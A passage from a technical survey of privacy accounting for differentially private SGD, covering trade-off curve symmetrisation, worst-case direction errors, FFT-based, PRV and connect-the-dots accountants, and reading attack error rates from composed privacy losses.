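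The alternative is to make each step's curve symmetric before composing, which Dong and colleagues do with an operator C_q. Applied to G_{1/σ}, C_q takes the lower of the one-step curves f and f⁻¹ at each α, then takes the convex envelope of that minimum. The resulting curve follows f up to α = Φ(−1/(2σ)), then a straight line of slope −1, then f⁻¹. Their bound for a whole run is the T-fold composition of this symmetric curve.

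Making each step symmetric before composing gives a valid bound, but it is never tighter than composing first, and it can be much looser. The symmetric step's curve lies on or below both f and f⁻¹, and composition preserves this ordering, so its T-fold composition lies on or below both f_T and f_T⁻¹. The symmetric curve describes a record that can leave strong evidence when present and equally strong evidence when absent. No real record behaves this way under Poisson sampling, but under the composed bound, the attacker can collect both kinds of evidence for thousands of steps.

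The cost shows up clearly in the limit of many steps with a small sampling rate, when q√T stays fixed and both bounds approach Gaussian curves. The limit that Zheng and colleagues cite for composing first has μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), while Dong and colleagues derive a larger value for the symmetrised steps. The last two columns below follow from these two formulas:

| Setting | Quantity | Compose first | Symmetrise each step first |
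|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1, q√T = 1 | μ | 1.31 | 1.71 |
| σ = 1, q√T = 1 | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives | 51% | 67% |
| σ = 9.4, q√T = 14.65 (the CIFAR-10 run) | μ | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| σ = 9.4, q√T = 14.65 (the CIFAR-10 run) | Highest true positive rate at 10% false positives | 61% | 64% |

The loss is small for the CIFAR-10 run because heavy noise already makes each step nearly symmetric. With σ = 1, the order of the two operations matters a lot.

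### Mistakes in choosing the worst case

For a single step with Poisson sampling, the remove profile is at least as high as the add profile at every ε ≥ 0. Some accountants have therefore composed only the remove direction. Lebeda and colleagues show that this is not safe in general, because the direction that is worse for one step may not be worse for two.

Their counterexample is a mechanism that outputs a single bit. Without the record it outputs 0 with probability 3/4. If the record is in the batch, the mechanism outputs 1 with probability 3/4. With q = 1/2, a dataset that contains the record therefore produces 0 and 1 equally often. The exact profiles are:

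| Steps | ε | δ for removing | δ for adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| 2 | log(4/3) ≈ 0.29 | 0.167 | 0.229 |
| 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

After two steps, an accountant that checked only removal would report δ = 0.167 at ε ≈ 0.29, when the true value is 0.229. The curves for removal and addition cross, so neither direction is worse at every ε. Lebeda and colleagues found the same crossing in simulations with Laplace noise, whose density falls off exponentially on both sides. The crossing became less visible with more steps, as both directions approached a Gaussian limit.

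An accountant can avoid this problem by composing both directions and taking the larger δ, as Google's library does. Composing both may be unnecessary for DP-SGD. Lebeda and colleagues conjecture that with Gaussian noise, removal is always the worse direction at ε ≥ 0, and they found no counterexample in a wide range of settings. They have not proved it, so composing only the removal direction halves the computation but carries a small risk of understating δ.

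A more damaging mistake is to use the Poisson pair for batches that weren't drawn by Poisson sampling. If every batch has a fixed size, a record that enters a batch replaces another, so the clipped sum can change by 2C instead of C. For q = 0.001, σ = 0.8, T = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Lebeda and colleagues compute ε = 0.96 with Poisson sampling and 15.26 with fixed-size batches. Someone who trained with fixed-size batches but reported the Poisson value would be claiming a strong privacy guarantee for a run that has hardly any.

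They also correct a 2020 paper by Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, which claimed that the two sampling methods have identical profiles when a record is replaced. That paper set all the other records to zero. This gives the worst case for Poisson sampling, but with fixed-size batches the worst case occurs when the other records point in the opposite direction. When a record is replaced under fixed-size batches, its worst gradient can also change direction between steps, so checking two directions may not be enough.

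### What the pair assumes

This analysis assumes that the attacker sees the model after every step. If only the final model is released, the true curve may be higher. However, Bok (2026) notes in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* that the better bounds for that case need restrictive assumptions, such as a convex loss function.

The pair also covers the worst case, in which the record's gradient reaches the clipping bound C at every step and always points the same way, and the attacker can subtract everyone else's contribution exactly. In ordinary training, many gradients are shorter than C and their directions change as the model changes. The computed curve does not account for this, because a guarantee that did would depend on the private data.

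The attacker must not learn which batches contained the record, though they may know which other records took part, because the simulation of a step works for any choice of them. If the training log revealed the record's participation, the factor q would no longer protect it, and a record that took part in k steps would have only the protection of k steps without sampling.

The pair applies when the expected batch size qN is a public constant. DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by this number. If the software computes it from the actual dataset size, adding a record also changes the divisor, and the guarantee does not cover that change. Lebeda and colleagues regard this as a small detail for Poisson sampling. One way to deal with it is to estimate the dataset size privately.

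The guarantee concerns a record's presence, but hiding a record's contents requires a guarantee for replacement. Steinke shows that, in general, an (ε, δ) guarantee for adding or removing a record implies a (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ) guarantee for replacing one. With Poisson sampling, we can avoid the loss in this conversion, because Lebeda and colleagues prove that two mixtures form an exact pair for replacement. Both mixtures are centred on 0 with probability 1 − q. With probability q, one is centred on −1 and the other on +1.

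## Composing privacy losses numerically

A computer can closely approximate the distribution of a run's total privacy loss, Y₁ + … + Y_T, with a list of a few tens of thousands of probabilities. Accountants that use such lists differ mainly in how they convert the continuous distribution of the one-step loss into a list. The choice matters because the conversion error recurs at each of thousands of steps.

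### The calculation in order

With Poisson sampling, the loss ℓ(x) of a single step increases with the output x, so inverting it gives the distribution of Y. The loss is at most s exactly when the output is at most

x(s) = σ² log((e^s − 1 + q)/q) + 1/2.

For s above log(1 − q), the lowest possible loss, this means

Pr[Y ≤ s] = (1 − q) Φ(x(s)/σ) + q Φ((x(s) − 1)/σ).

The accountant then does the following:

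1. It chooses a truncation length L and keeps only losses between −L and L.
2. It lays n evenly spaced grid points s_j = jh over this range, where h = 2L/n and j runs from −n/2 to n/2 − 1. Each point receives a probability p_j, for instance the probability that Y falls within h/2 of it.
3. It computes the Fourier transform of the list, which consists of the n complex numbers p̂_k = Σ_j p_j e^(−2πijk/n).
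4. It raises each p̂_k to the power T.
5. It inverts the transform, which gives the probability r_j = (1/n) Σ_k p̂_k^T e^(2πijk/n) that the total loss of the run is s_j.
6. It reads off δ(ε) as the sum of (1 − e^(ε−s_j)) r_j over all grid points s_j above ε.

The fourth operation composes the steps. Each p̂_k is the average of an exponential of the one-step loss. Such averages multiply when the losses are independent, as in Rényi accounting, so the transform for T steps is the T-th power of the transform for one step. Unlike a Rényi profile, the n numbers p̂_k determine the list of probabilities completely.

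*Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT* (Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela, 2019) introduced this use of the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which computes the transform in about n log n operations for n grid points. Adding two independent losses directly requires multiplying every probability in one list by every probability in the other. With 42,000 grid points, that takes about 1.8 billion multiplications, while n log₂ n is about 650,000. If the noise or the sampling rate changes according to a fixed schedule, the accountant multiplies the transforms of the different steps instead of raising one transform to a power.

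One composition gives δ at every ε. Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021) point out in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* that a single pass through the list, keeping running totals of r_j and of e^(−s_j) r_j, is enough to compute the whole privacy profile. The same list also gives the trade-off curve. For the add direction, the accountant repeats the calculation with −X in place of Y.

### What each stage adds to the error

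Truncation omits steps whose loss falls outside the range from −L to L. If each step has probability m of a loss above L, the probability of at least one such loss in T steps is 1 − (1 − m)^T. A pessimistic accountant treats these losses as infinite and adds this probability to δ. Losses below −L are easier to handle because moving them up to −L can only raise δ.

Rounding each privacy loss to a grid with spacing h moves it by up to h/2. If all the losses move in the same direction, the total over T steps is off by up to Th/2. With 2,000 steps and a spacing of 0.001, ε could be off by as much as 1.

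Wrap-around occurs because the Fourier transform's factor e^(−2πijk/n) does not change when j increases by n, so total losses of s and s + 2L are treated as the same value. A total just above L reappears just above −L, where it no longer counts towards δ. Totals below −L reappear near L and do count, but under Q they are rarer than totals above L, so a range that is too short tends to understate δ.

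In the CIFAR-10 run, the total loss under Q is approximately normal with mean μ²/2 ≈ 1.23 and standard deviation μ = 1.57. With L = 4, about 4% of the totals would exceed L and wrap around, and the accountant would compute δ(3) as about 0.03 instead of about 0.06. A finer grid would not fix this, because the error comes from L being too small.

Floating-point error limits how small a δ the method can compute. The inverse transform computes each probability by averaging n terms, one per frequency, and some of these terms are close to 1 in size. The rounding error is therefore about as large for a tiny tail probability as for a large one. Gopi and colleagues work with a precision of about 10⁻¹⁵ and some 10,000 grid points, so they expect rounding error to become a problem around δ = 10⁻¹¹. In a test against the exact Gaussian profile, their bounds became meaningless below 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and their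 software accepts only values of δ above 10⁻¹⁰. This limit hardly affects the trade-off curve at ordinary false positive rates, because δ is simply subtracted in the formula for each line below the curve, so an error of 10⁻¹¹ in δ moves the line by 10⁻¹¹.

### Rounding every loss up

The earliest of these methods ensures that the rounding error is on the safe side, without bounding its size. In *Ratio Buckets*, Meiser and Mohammadi (2017) were concerned that loose composition bounds lead people to add more noise than necessary. The published version, *Tight on Budget?* (2018), addresses systems that an attacker may observe thousands or even millions of times. Their method, now known as privacy buckets, rounds each loss up to the next grid point. Higher losses mean a higher δ at every ε, so the result is pessimistic. Rounding down gives an optimistic estimate for comparison.

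They composed the lists directly, without Fourier transforms, but saved time by repeated squaring. Composing the list for one step with itself gives the list for two steps, composing that list with itself gives the list for four, and so on, so T steps take about log₂ T rounds.

Rounding up produces a large error over many steps. If the one-step loss is spread over several grid cells, rounding raises its mean by about h/2, and these increases add up. For the CIFAR-10 run, a spacing of 0.005 would add about 5 to a total loss whose true mean is 1.23.

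The original Fourier accountant multiplied the probability density of the loss at each grid point by h and replaced the integral for δ(ε) with a sum. Koskela and colleagues used the exponential moments of the loss to bound the errors from truncation and wrap-around. To find the ε for a given δ, they used Newton's method. This requires the derivative δ′(ε), which takes little extra computation because it is a sum over the same list. *Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* extended the error analysis to all the parameters of the algorithm, so users can choose them to reach a desired accuracy.

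Guaranteeing this accuracy took a lot of computation, however. According to Gopi and colleagues, the running time for T identical steps grew in proportion to T^1.5/δ_err, where δ_err is the permitted error in δ. (This and the similar rates below omit logarithmic factors and assume that the privacy loss of each step shrinks as 1/√T, which keeps the total moderate.) Since δ_err must be far smaller than δ, dividing by it makes the bound very large.

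### The PRV accountant

Gopi and colleagues removed most of this overhead with the privacy loss random variable (PRV) accountant. It assigns each grid point the probability that the loss lies within h/2 of it, then shifts the grid by a small constant so that the discretized loss has the same mean as the truncated loss.

The shift makes the average rounding error exactly zero. Some losses still move up and others down, but over many steps the movements largely cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent bounded variables, makes this precise. The rounding errors of T steps are independent, have mean zero and lie in an interval of width h, so the probability that their sum exceeds t in size is at most

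2 exp(−2t²/(Th²)).

The total error therefore grows like h√T instead of hT.

Their error theorem lets the user choose a permitted error ε_err in ε and a permitted error δ_err in δ. The spacing must be

h = ε_err / √((T/2) log(12/δ_err)).

If L is also large enough, the computed profile δ̂ satisfies, for every ε ≥ 0,

δ̂(ε + ε_err) − δ_err ≤ δ(ε) ≤ δ̂(ε − ε_err) + δ_err.

The right-hand side is a pessimistic bound and the left-hand side is an optimistic one. With this h, the probability that rounding moves the total by more than ε_err is at most δ_err/6, by Hoeffding's inequality. The rest of δ_err covers truncation and wrap-around.

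How large L must be depends on how often large losses occur. Gopi and colleagues prove that if a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private, its loss exceeds ε + 2 in size with probability at most 4δ/3. This leads to the rule

L ≥ 2 + max{ε_err + ε_run(δ_err/4), ε_step(δ_err/(8T))},

where ε_run(δ) and ε_step(δ) are the values of ε at the given δ for the whole run and for a single step. The rule looks circular, since ε_run is what the accountant is supposed to find, but any upper bound will do. A Rényi accountant can supply one quickly, and a loose bound only makes the grid longer than necessary.

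For the CIFAR-10 run with ε_err = 0.1 and δ_err = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives h ≈ 0.00063. On the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57, ε_run(δ_err/4) is about 11.2, so L is about 13.3 and the grid has roughly 42,000 points. If all the rounding errors could have the same sign, the spacing would have to be 0.0001. This advantage in spacing grows with T, reaching a factor of nearly 80 at 300,000 steps, the upper end of what Gopi and colleagues consider typical.

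The running time is proportional to (L/h) log(L/h). For identical steps, T affects time and memory mainly through h, so both grow like √T. If all T steps differ, each needs its own transform, and the time grows like T^1.5.

Gopi and colleagues tested the accountant on several DP-SGD settings. With q = 1, where the exact Gaussian profile is known, the true values lay between the two bounds, which were 2ε_err apart in ε. With q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the bounds stayed close as the number of steps grew. The Rényi accountant gave a considerably higher ε, and an accountant based on the central limit theorem gave an ε well below the true value.

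They also compared the PRV accountant with a later version of the Fourier accountant. With q = 0.01, σ = 0.8 and a spacing of 0.0008 for both, the Fourier accountant's bounds were reasonable for 10 steps but deteriorated quickly as the number of steps increased to 1,000. They then timed both programs on a 3.3 GHz Intel Xeon processor with q = 0.004 and σ = 0.8, after tuning them to similar accuracy at ε = 1.5. The PRV accountant was up to a few orders of magnitude faster. They could not time the Fourier accountant beyond 2,000 steps because it became unstable.

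### Coarser grids for later stages

A single grid has to be fine enough for one step and long enough for the whole run. Ghazi, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Privacy Accounting via Evolving Discretization*, noticed that no stage of the calculation needs a grid that is both fine and long. The privacy loss from a few steps is small, so it fits in a short range. The loss from many steps needs a long range, but coarser rounding matters less there because the loss is more spread out and few additions remain.

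Their two-stage algorithm first composes about √T steps on a short, fine grid. It then transfers the result to a longer, coarser grid, matching the mean again, and composes √T copies of it. The table compares how the grids scale with T, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Accountant | Length of range | Spacing | Grid points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier accountant, 2021 analysis | T^0.5 | 1/T | T^1.5 |
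| PRV | constant | 1/T^0.5 | T^0.5 |
| Two-stage, first stage | 1/T^0.25 | 1/T^0.5 | T^0.25 |
| Two-stage, second stage | constant | 1/T^0.25 | T^0.25 |

The two-stage algorithm has the same kind of guarantee as the PRV accountant, with separate permitted errors in ε and δ. Using more stages, each of which doubles the number of steps, reduces the running time to a power of log T. For T different mechanisms, the running time is roughly proportional to T, which is close to the best possible because the program has to read T inputs.

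The practical gain so far is modest. Ghazi and colleagues tested the two-stage version on 65,536 steps with q = 0.2 and noise of standard deviation about 227, chosen to give ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. It ran 2.66 times as fast as the PRV accountant, with nearly identical estimates. Based on the exponents alone, the speedup would be about 8, but constants and logarithmic factors reduce it. They did not test the multi-stage version, and they describe its analysis as quite loose and its purpose as mainly theoretical. A saddle-point approximation avoids the growing grid, and the amount of computation it needs does not depend on T.

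### Connecting the dots

The PRV accountant prevents rounding errors from building up, but its result is neither pessimistic nor optimistic until the user adds the error margins. *Connect the Dots* (Doroshenko, Ghazi and colleagues, 2022) gives a method that keeps the errors small and makes them all pessimistic.

Their method starts from the one-step profile instead of the distribution of the loss. Choose grid points ε₁ < … < ε_m and write x_i = e^(ε_i), with x₀ = 0. Let D_i be the exact one-step δ at ε_i, with D₀ = 1. Plot the points (x_i, D_i), join neighbours with straight lines, and continue from the last point with a horizontal line. The joined-up graph is the profile of a pair of discrete distributions, whose probabilities come from the slopes. Let

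g_i = (D_{i−1} − D_i)/(x_i − x_{i−1}) for i = 1, …, m, and g_{m+1} = 0.

Then the outcome with likelihood ratio x_i has probabilities

P(x_i) = g_i − g_{i+1} and Q(x_i) = x_i P(x_i).

The remaining probability under P, which is 1 − g₁, belongs to an outcome that is impossible under Q. The remaining probability under Q is D_m, and it belongs to an outcome with infinite loss. (The algorithm as printed assigns this last outcome the limit of δ as ε grows, which is zero for Gaussian noise. The probabilities under Q would then add up to slightly less than 1.)

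The formula for P follows from the slope of the profile. The downward slope of δ as a function of e^ε is the probability under P that the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε. So if the slope changes from g_i to g_{i+1} at a grid point, P assigns that point probability g_i − g_{i+1}. These differences are nonnegative because the exact profile is convex in e^ε, and 1 − g₁ is nonnegative because δ is always at least 1 − e^ε.

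Convexity also keeps the joined-up graph on or above the exact profile, which makes the result pessimistic. The horizontal line at the end stays above the exact profile too, because the profile keeps falling. The discrete pair's δ is therefore at least the true δ at every ε, including negative ε. This means the pair dominates the training step, so its T-fold composition gives a valid bound for the run.

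The result is also the best possible pessimistic bound for a given grid. If a pair's losses all lie on the grid, its profile is linear in e^ε between neighbouring grid points. A pessimistic pair's profile must also be at least D_i at each grid point, so it lies on or above the joined-up graph everywhere. Composition preserves this ordering, so the bound is still the best for that grid after T steps. A finer or better-placed grid can still improve it.

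A deliberately coarse grid shows how much the method gains over rounding up. Take Gaussian noise with μ = 1 and allow only the losses −1, 0, 1 and infinity. The exact values of δ at the three finite points are 0.679, 0.383 and 0.127. Connecting them gives the four losses probabilities of 0.149, 0.319, 0.405 and 0.127 under Q. Rounding every loss up gives 0.067, 0.242, 0.383 and 0.309, with far more probability on an infinite loss. The resulting profiles are:

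| ε | Exact δ | Connecting the dots | Rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.551 |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.286 | 0.459 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.309 |

The connect-the-dots method gives exact values at the grid points and slightly overestimates between them. Rounding up overestimates at every point in the table.

Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT*, describe this construction as a random split. A likelihood ratio that falls between two grid points moves to one of them at random, with probabilities chosen to keep its mean under P unchanged, so first-order errors cancel. Their accountant is for batches drawn in a different way. There, the error in the mean privacy loss is proportional to the square of the permitted error in ε, whereas with one-way rounding it is proportional to the permitted error itself.

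The same cancellation helps ordinary DP-SGD. On a fine grid, the split raises the mean loss of each step by about h²/12, while rounding up raises it by h/2. For the CIFAR-10 run with a spacing of h = 0.005, the split adds about 0.004 to the mean loss over all 2,000 steps, compared with 5 for rounding up.

Doroshenko and colleagues tested the method with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. At a spacing of 0.005, it gave a much tighter ε than the privacy buckets in Google's library, in slightly more time. The library needed a spacing of 0.000075 to reach similar accuracy, which made it about 300 times slower than the new method. The new method also gave tighter bounds than the PRV accountant at equal spacing, in less time. The PRV accountant came close only with a grid 6.7 times as fine. One likely reason is that the PRV accountant has to widen its bounds to allow for worst-case rounding error, while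 connecting the dots does not.

The method has no formula for how far its bound may lie above the true value. Ghazi and colleagues estimate that its running time grows in proportion to T, so the PRV accountant should eventually become faster as T increases. Users can check the accuracy of a particular result by also computing an optimistic bound, whose joined-up graph must stay below the exact profile. To build one, Doroshenko and colleagues draw tangents to the profile, find the points where these meet the neighbouring grid lines, and take the lower edge of the convex hull of those points. They prove that no single optimistic bound is best at every ε.

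### Two constraints instead of a grid

*Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (Cadir, Najib and Shkel, 2026) presents an alternative that doesn't use the Fourier transform. It bounds the one-step trade-off curve above and below by two simpler curves, each defined by two (ε, δ) constraints, and composes those curves exactly.

Suppose each step satisfies both (ε₁, δ₁) and (ε₂, δ₂), with ε₁ > ε₂ and δ₁ < δ₂, and that neither constraint implies the other. The least private mechanism that meets both is easy to describe. With probability δ₁ it reveals whether the record is present. Otherwise it reports one bit by randomised response, giving the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1). It uses ε = ε₁ with probability

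w = (δ₂ − δ₁)(e^(ε₁) + 1) / ((1 − δ₁)(e^(ε₁) − e^(ε₂)))

and ε = ε₂ with probability 1 − w, and it discloses which of the two it used.

The probability that at least one of T steps reveals the record outright is 1 − (1 − δ₁)^T. Otherwise, each response contributes a loss of ±ε₁ or ±ε₂, and the number contributing ±ε₁ follows a binomial distribution. The total loss depends only on how often each of the four values occurs. Cadir and colleagues derive the exact composed curve from these counts and prove that no mechanism meeting the two constraints at every step can be less private.

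The method encloses a trade-off curve f between a lower and an upper curve. The lower curve uses the two constraints below f that leave the least area between the curves. These constraints are tangent lines, so each corresponds to an (ε, δ) pair from the exact privacy profile. The upper curve uses chords that join points of f. Composing the lower curve gives a pessimistic bound for the run, and composing the upper curve gives an optimistic one. For Gaussian noise with μ = 1, both bounds were close to the exact curve after 3 and 10 steps.

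The lower curve is a case of connecting the dots, with ±ε₁ and ±ε₂ as the only finite grid points. Cadir and colleagues place these points to fit the curve, while a Fourier accountant needs many evenly spaced ones. They consider Fourier methods harder to use and more computationally demanding, but acknowledge that these methods can already come arbitrarily close to the exact answer. With two constraints, the one-step error of their own method is fixed and accumulates with every step. They expect the bounds to become arbitrarily tight with more constraints, but leave that extension to future work.

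The method is not ready for DP-SGD. Its rules for choosing the constraints assume a symmetric, strictly convex curve, but the curve of a step with random batches is not symmetric. Making it symmetric before composing loosens the bound and introduces a straight segment, so the curve is no longer strictly convex. The amount of computation is another obstacle at thousands of steps, since 2,000 steps can be divided among the four loss values in about 1.3 billion ways.

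## Reading the trade-off curve from the composed privacy losses

A Fourier accountant produces a list of probabilities for the total privacy loss of a run. Kulynych and colleagues read the trade-off curve directly from two such lists, one for outputs drawn from P and one for outputs drawn from Q. Here X and Y stand for the total losses in these two cases, not single-step losses. Their algorithm needs no (ε, δ) pairs, and it gives the exact curve of the discrete pair that the accountant composed.

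### From a threshold to a point on the curve

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best attack declares the record present if the total loss exceeds a threshold t. The loss is distributed as X if the record is absent and as Y if it is present, so the false positive rate is α = Pr[X > t] and the false negative rate is β = Pr[Y ≤ t]. For continuous losses, varying t over its full range traces out the whole curve.

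With a finite list, thresholds alone give only finitely many values of α. To reach the values in between, the attacker has to randomise when the loss exactly equals t. The algorithm finds f(α) as follows:

1. It takes t to be the smallest loss in the list for X with Pr[X > t] ≤ α.
2. It computes γ = (α − Pr[X > t]) / Pr[X = t], the probability of declaring "present" when the loss equals t. This brings the false positive rate to exactly α.
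3. It returns f(α) = Pr[Y ≤ t] − γ Pr[Y = t].

To prove that no other test does better, let φ* be this test and φ any other test with a false positive rate of at most α. Where Q is more than e^t times P, φ* always declares "present", so φ* − φ can't be negative. Where Q is less than e^t times P, φ* never declares "present", so φ* − φ can't be positive. The product (φ* − φ)(Q − e^t P) is therefore nonnegative for every output. Summing it over all outputs shows that the true positive rate of φ* minus that of φ is at least e^t times the difference in their false positive rates, taken in the same order. That difference is nonnegative, so the true positive rate of φ* is at least as high as that of φ.

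As α increases from one value of Pr[X > s] to the next, t stays fixed and γ rises linearly, so β falls linearly. The slope is −e^t because Pr[Y = t] is e^t times Pr[X = t]. The curve is therefore piecewise linear, with corners at (Pr[X > s], Pr[Y ≤ s]) for the losses s in the list. Each segment lies on the line β = 1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α for ε = t, so the curve agrees with the envelope of lines from the privacy profile.

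### Two steps by hand

Suppose each step outputs one bit. Without the record it is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, and with the record these probabilities are reversed. The loss of one step is then −log 3 for a 0 and +log 3 for a 1. Two steps have three possible total losses:

| Total loss s | Outputs | Pr[X = s] | Pr[Y = s] | α = Pr[X > s] | β = Pr[Y ≤ s] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
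| 2 log 3 ≈ 2.20 | 1, 1 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 |
| −2 log 3 ≈ −2.20 | 0, 0 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.4375 | 0.0625 |

The last two columns give three corners of the curve: (0, 1), (0.0625, 0.4375) and (0.4375, 0.0625). The fourth corner, (1, 0), comes from a threshold below every loss.

For α = 0.1, the smallest loss with Pr[X > t] ≤ 0.1 is t = 0. Then γ = (0.1 − 0.0625)/0.375 = 0.1, and β = 0.4375 − 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.4. The attacker always declares "present" after two 1s, and does so with probability 0.1 after a mixed pair. Leaving out the randomisation would give β = 0.4375, which overstates privacy. The second step lowers the attacker's false negative rate at α = 0.1 from 0.7 to 0.4.

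The table also gives the attack advantage, the largest possible difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The best threshold for it is zero, because declaring "present" gains more true positives than false ones exactly when Q exceeds P. The advantage is therefore

Pr[Y > 0] − Pr[X > 0] = 0.5625 − 0.0625 = 0.5.

This equals δ(0). If the record is present half the time, an attacker with advantage η guesses correctly with probability (1 + η)/2, which is 75% here. For the CIFAR-10 run, the advantage is about 0.57 and the accuracy is about 78%.

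In the example, the advantage is also 0.5 after one step. The second step leaves it unchanged because the one-step and two-step curves touch at (0.25, 0.25). The two-step curve is far lower at α = 0.1, but the advantage doesn't reflect this difference.

### Why joining the corners is safe

The algorithm draws straight segments between the corners of the discrete pair's trade-off curve. These segments are part of that curve, because an attacker who faced the discrete pair could reach every point on them by randomising ties. The discrete pair dominates the mechanism, so its whole curve lies on or below the mechanism's true curve. Joining points sampled from the true curve would instead overstate privacy.

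In the Gaussian example with μ = 1, Doroshenko and colleagues' construction on the coarse grid of losses −1, 0 and 1 gives a discrete pair whose trade-off curve has corners at (0, 0.873), (0.149, 0.468), (0.468, 0.149) and (0.873, 0). At α = 0.149, the true curve has β = 0.516, well above the second corner. At α = 0.1, the segment between the first two corners gives β = 0.601, below the true value of 0.611, while the chord between sampled points of the true curve gave 0.622, above it.

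For this single step, each sloping segment lies on a tangent to the true curve, and neighbouring tangents cross at the corners. After composition, the segments may no longer touch the true curve, but they still can't rise above it, because the product of dominating pairs dominates the whole run.

This argument holds only if the discrete pair is dominating. The PRV accountant doesn't guarantee that, so a curve read from its lists is a valid bound only once we allow for the accountant's error.

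### The ends of the curve

At α = 0, the attacker must never declare an absent record present. With Gaussian noise, every output is possible even when the record is absent, so the attacker can never declare "present" and the true curve starts at f(0) = 1. The discrete pair's curve starts lower, at 1 − Pr[Y = ∞], because an infinite loss proves that the record was present. Kulynych and colleagues found that the computed f(0) was usually within 10⁻¹⁰ of 1.

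At the other end, the computed curve reaches zero at α = 1 − Pr[X = −∞], while the true curve reaches it only at α = 1. In the coarse Gaussian example, each end is off by 0.127, but both errors are tiny on a realistic grid.

Even a tiny probability of infinite loss can matter when bounding attacks at false positive rates so small that the true positive rate is around 10⁻¹⁰. It can also matter when summarising the computed curve by a μ-GDP guarantee, because every G_μ with finite μ starts at exactly 1 and so cannot lie entirely below a curve that starts lower. Software that fits μ therefore has to handle the curve near a false positive rate of zero separately. For a mechanism that sometimes publishes a record outright, f(0) < 1 reflects a real privacy failure rather than a numerical artefact.

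Truncation can also leave X and Y with different lists of possible losses. Google's library drops very small tail probabilities during composition, and it may drop different tails for X than for Y. The same position in the two lists may then correspond to different losses, so an implementation must look up Pr[Y ≤ t] by the value of t.

Summing α from the highest losses of X and β from the lowest losses of Y is safe, because any missing probability makes both error rates too small and moves the curve down or to the left. Computing β as 1 − Pr[Y > t] is not safe if the list for Y is missing part of its upper tail, because the missing probability is then counted as false negatives.

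### Making the curve symmetric

The two lists compare P with Q in one order only, so software still has to symmetrise the curve. The slope passes −1 at the corner for threshold zero, (Pr[X > 0], Pr[Y ≤ 0]). Researchers conjecture that removal is the worse direction for DP-SGD at every ε ≥ 0. If so, the middle segment of the symmetric curve has slope −1 and runs from this corner to its mirror image, (Pr[Y ≤ 0], Pr[X > 0]).

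The formula that Kulynych and colleagues give for the middle stretch keeps β constant. This must be a mistake, because the curve would then jump at the end of the stretch and would not be convex. The formula agrees with the description above once the slope is corrected.

A second, less obvious difficulty concerns their claim that the curve for either direction can serve as the input. Their formula has another case, for curves whose slope passes −1 below the diagonal α = β, where it takes the higher of f and f⁻¹. The original result by Dong and colleagues assumes that the input's profile at ε ≥ 0 is valid in both orders, which isn't true of DP-SGD's profile for adding a record.

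For a single step with q = 0.5 and σ = 1, using the wrong direction would give a maximum true positive rate of 17.4% at a false positive rate of 10%, but an attacker can reach 24.5%. Tran and colleagues define symmetrisation as the convex envelope of the lower of f and f⁻¹, which is safe whether the input is f or f⁻¹. The advantage needs no correction because it is the same in both directions.

### From numerical error to a band around the curve

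The PRV accountant's profile δ̂ has permitted errors of ε_err in ε and δ_err in δ, which place the true δ(ε) between δ̂(ε + ε_err) − δ_err and δ̂(ε − ε_err) + δ_err. Gopi and colleagues prove the lemma behind these bounds for every real ε, so the bounds also cover the right-hand part of the trade-off curve. Let f̂ be the curve that belongs to δ̂. Substituting the two bounds into f(α) = sup [1 − δ(ε) − e^ε α] and shifting ε by ε_err gives

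f̂(e^(ε_err) α) − δ_err ≤ f(α) ≤ f̂(e^(−ε_err) α) + δ_err,

where f̂ counts as zero beyond α = 1. An error in δ moves the curve up or down by the same amount. An error in ε stretches or compresses the α axis.

For the CIFAR-10 run, f̂ is the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57. At a false positive rate of 10%, the computed true positive rate is 61.4%. With ε_err = 0.1 and a negligible δ_err, the actual rate lies between 59.2% and 63.5%. With ε_err = 0.01, the range shrinks to 61.1–61.6%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ε_err = 0.1 raises the bound on the true positive rate only from 6.4% to 6.8%. An uncertainty of 0.1 in ε is therefore noticeable but rarely important for reading error rates from the curve.

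An accountant that computes separate pessimistic and optimistic profiles gives the band directly. The pessimistic profile is too high, so its curve is the lower edge, and the optimistic profile gives the upper edge. Applying both of Doroshenko and colleagues' constructions to the Gaussian example with μ = 1, again with only −1, 0 and 1 as finite losses, gives these false negative rates:

| α | Lower edge (pessimistic) | Exact curve | Upper edge (optimistic) |
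|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.873 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.846 | 0.908 | 0.973 |
| 0.1 | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.728 |
| 0.3 | 0.317 | 0.317 | 0.458 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.037 |

The lower (pessimistic) edge is very close to the exact curve in the middle but poor at the ends. The upper (optimistic) edge is loose nearly everywhere on a grid this coarse, so a wide band doesn't necessarily mean that the pessimistic curve is bad. The optimistic construction also needs zero to be a grid point. If P and Q are identical, the loss is always zero, and any pair whose loss is never zero is easier to tell apart.

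Only the lower edge is a privacy guarantee. The upper edge limits how far a better calculation could raise the lower edge, provided some pair of neighbouring datasets attains the worst case at every step. Such a pair exists for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling.

*Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) reports only the pessimistic estimates as guarantees and uses the optimistic ones to measure how much of the reported ε comes from discretisation.

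### Speed and software

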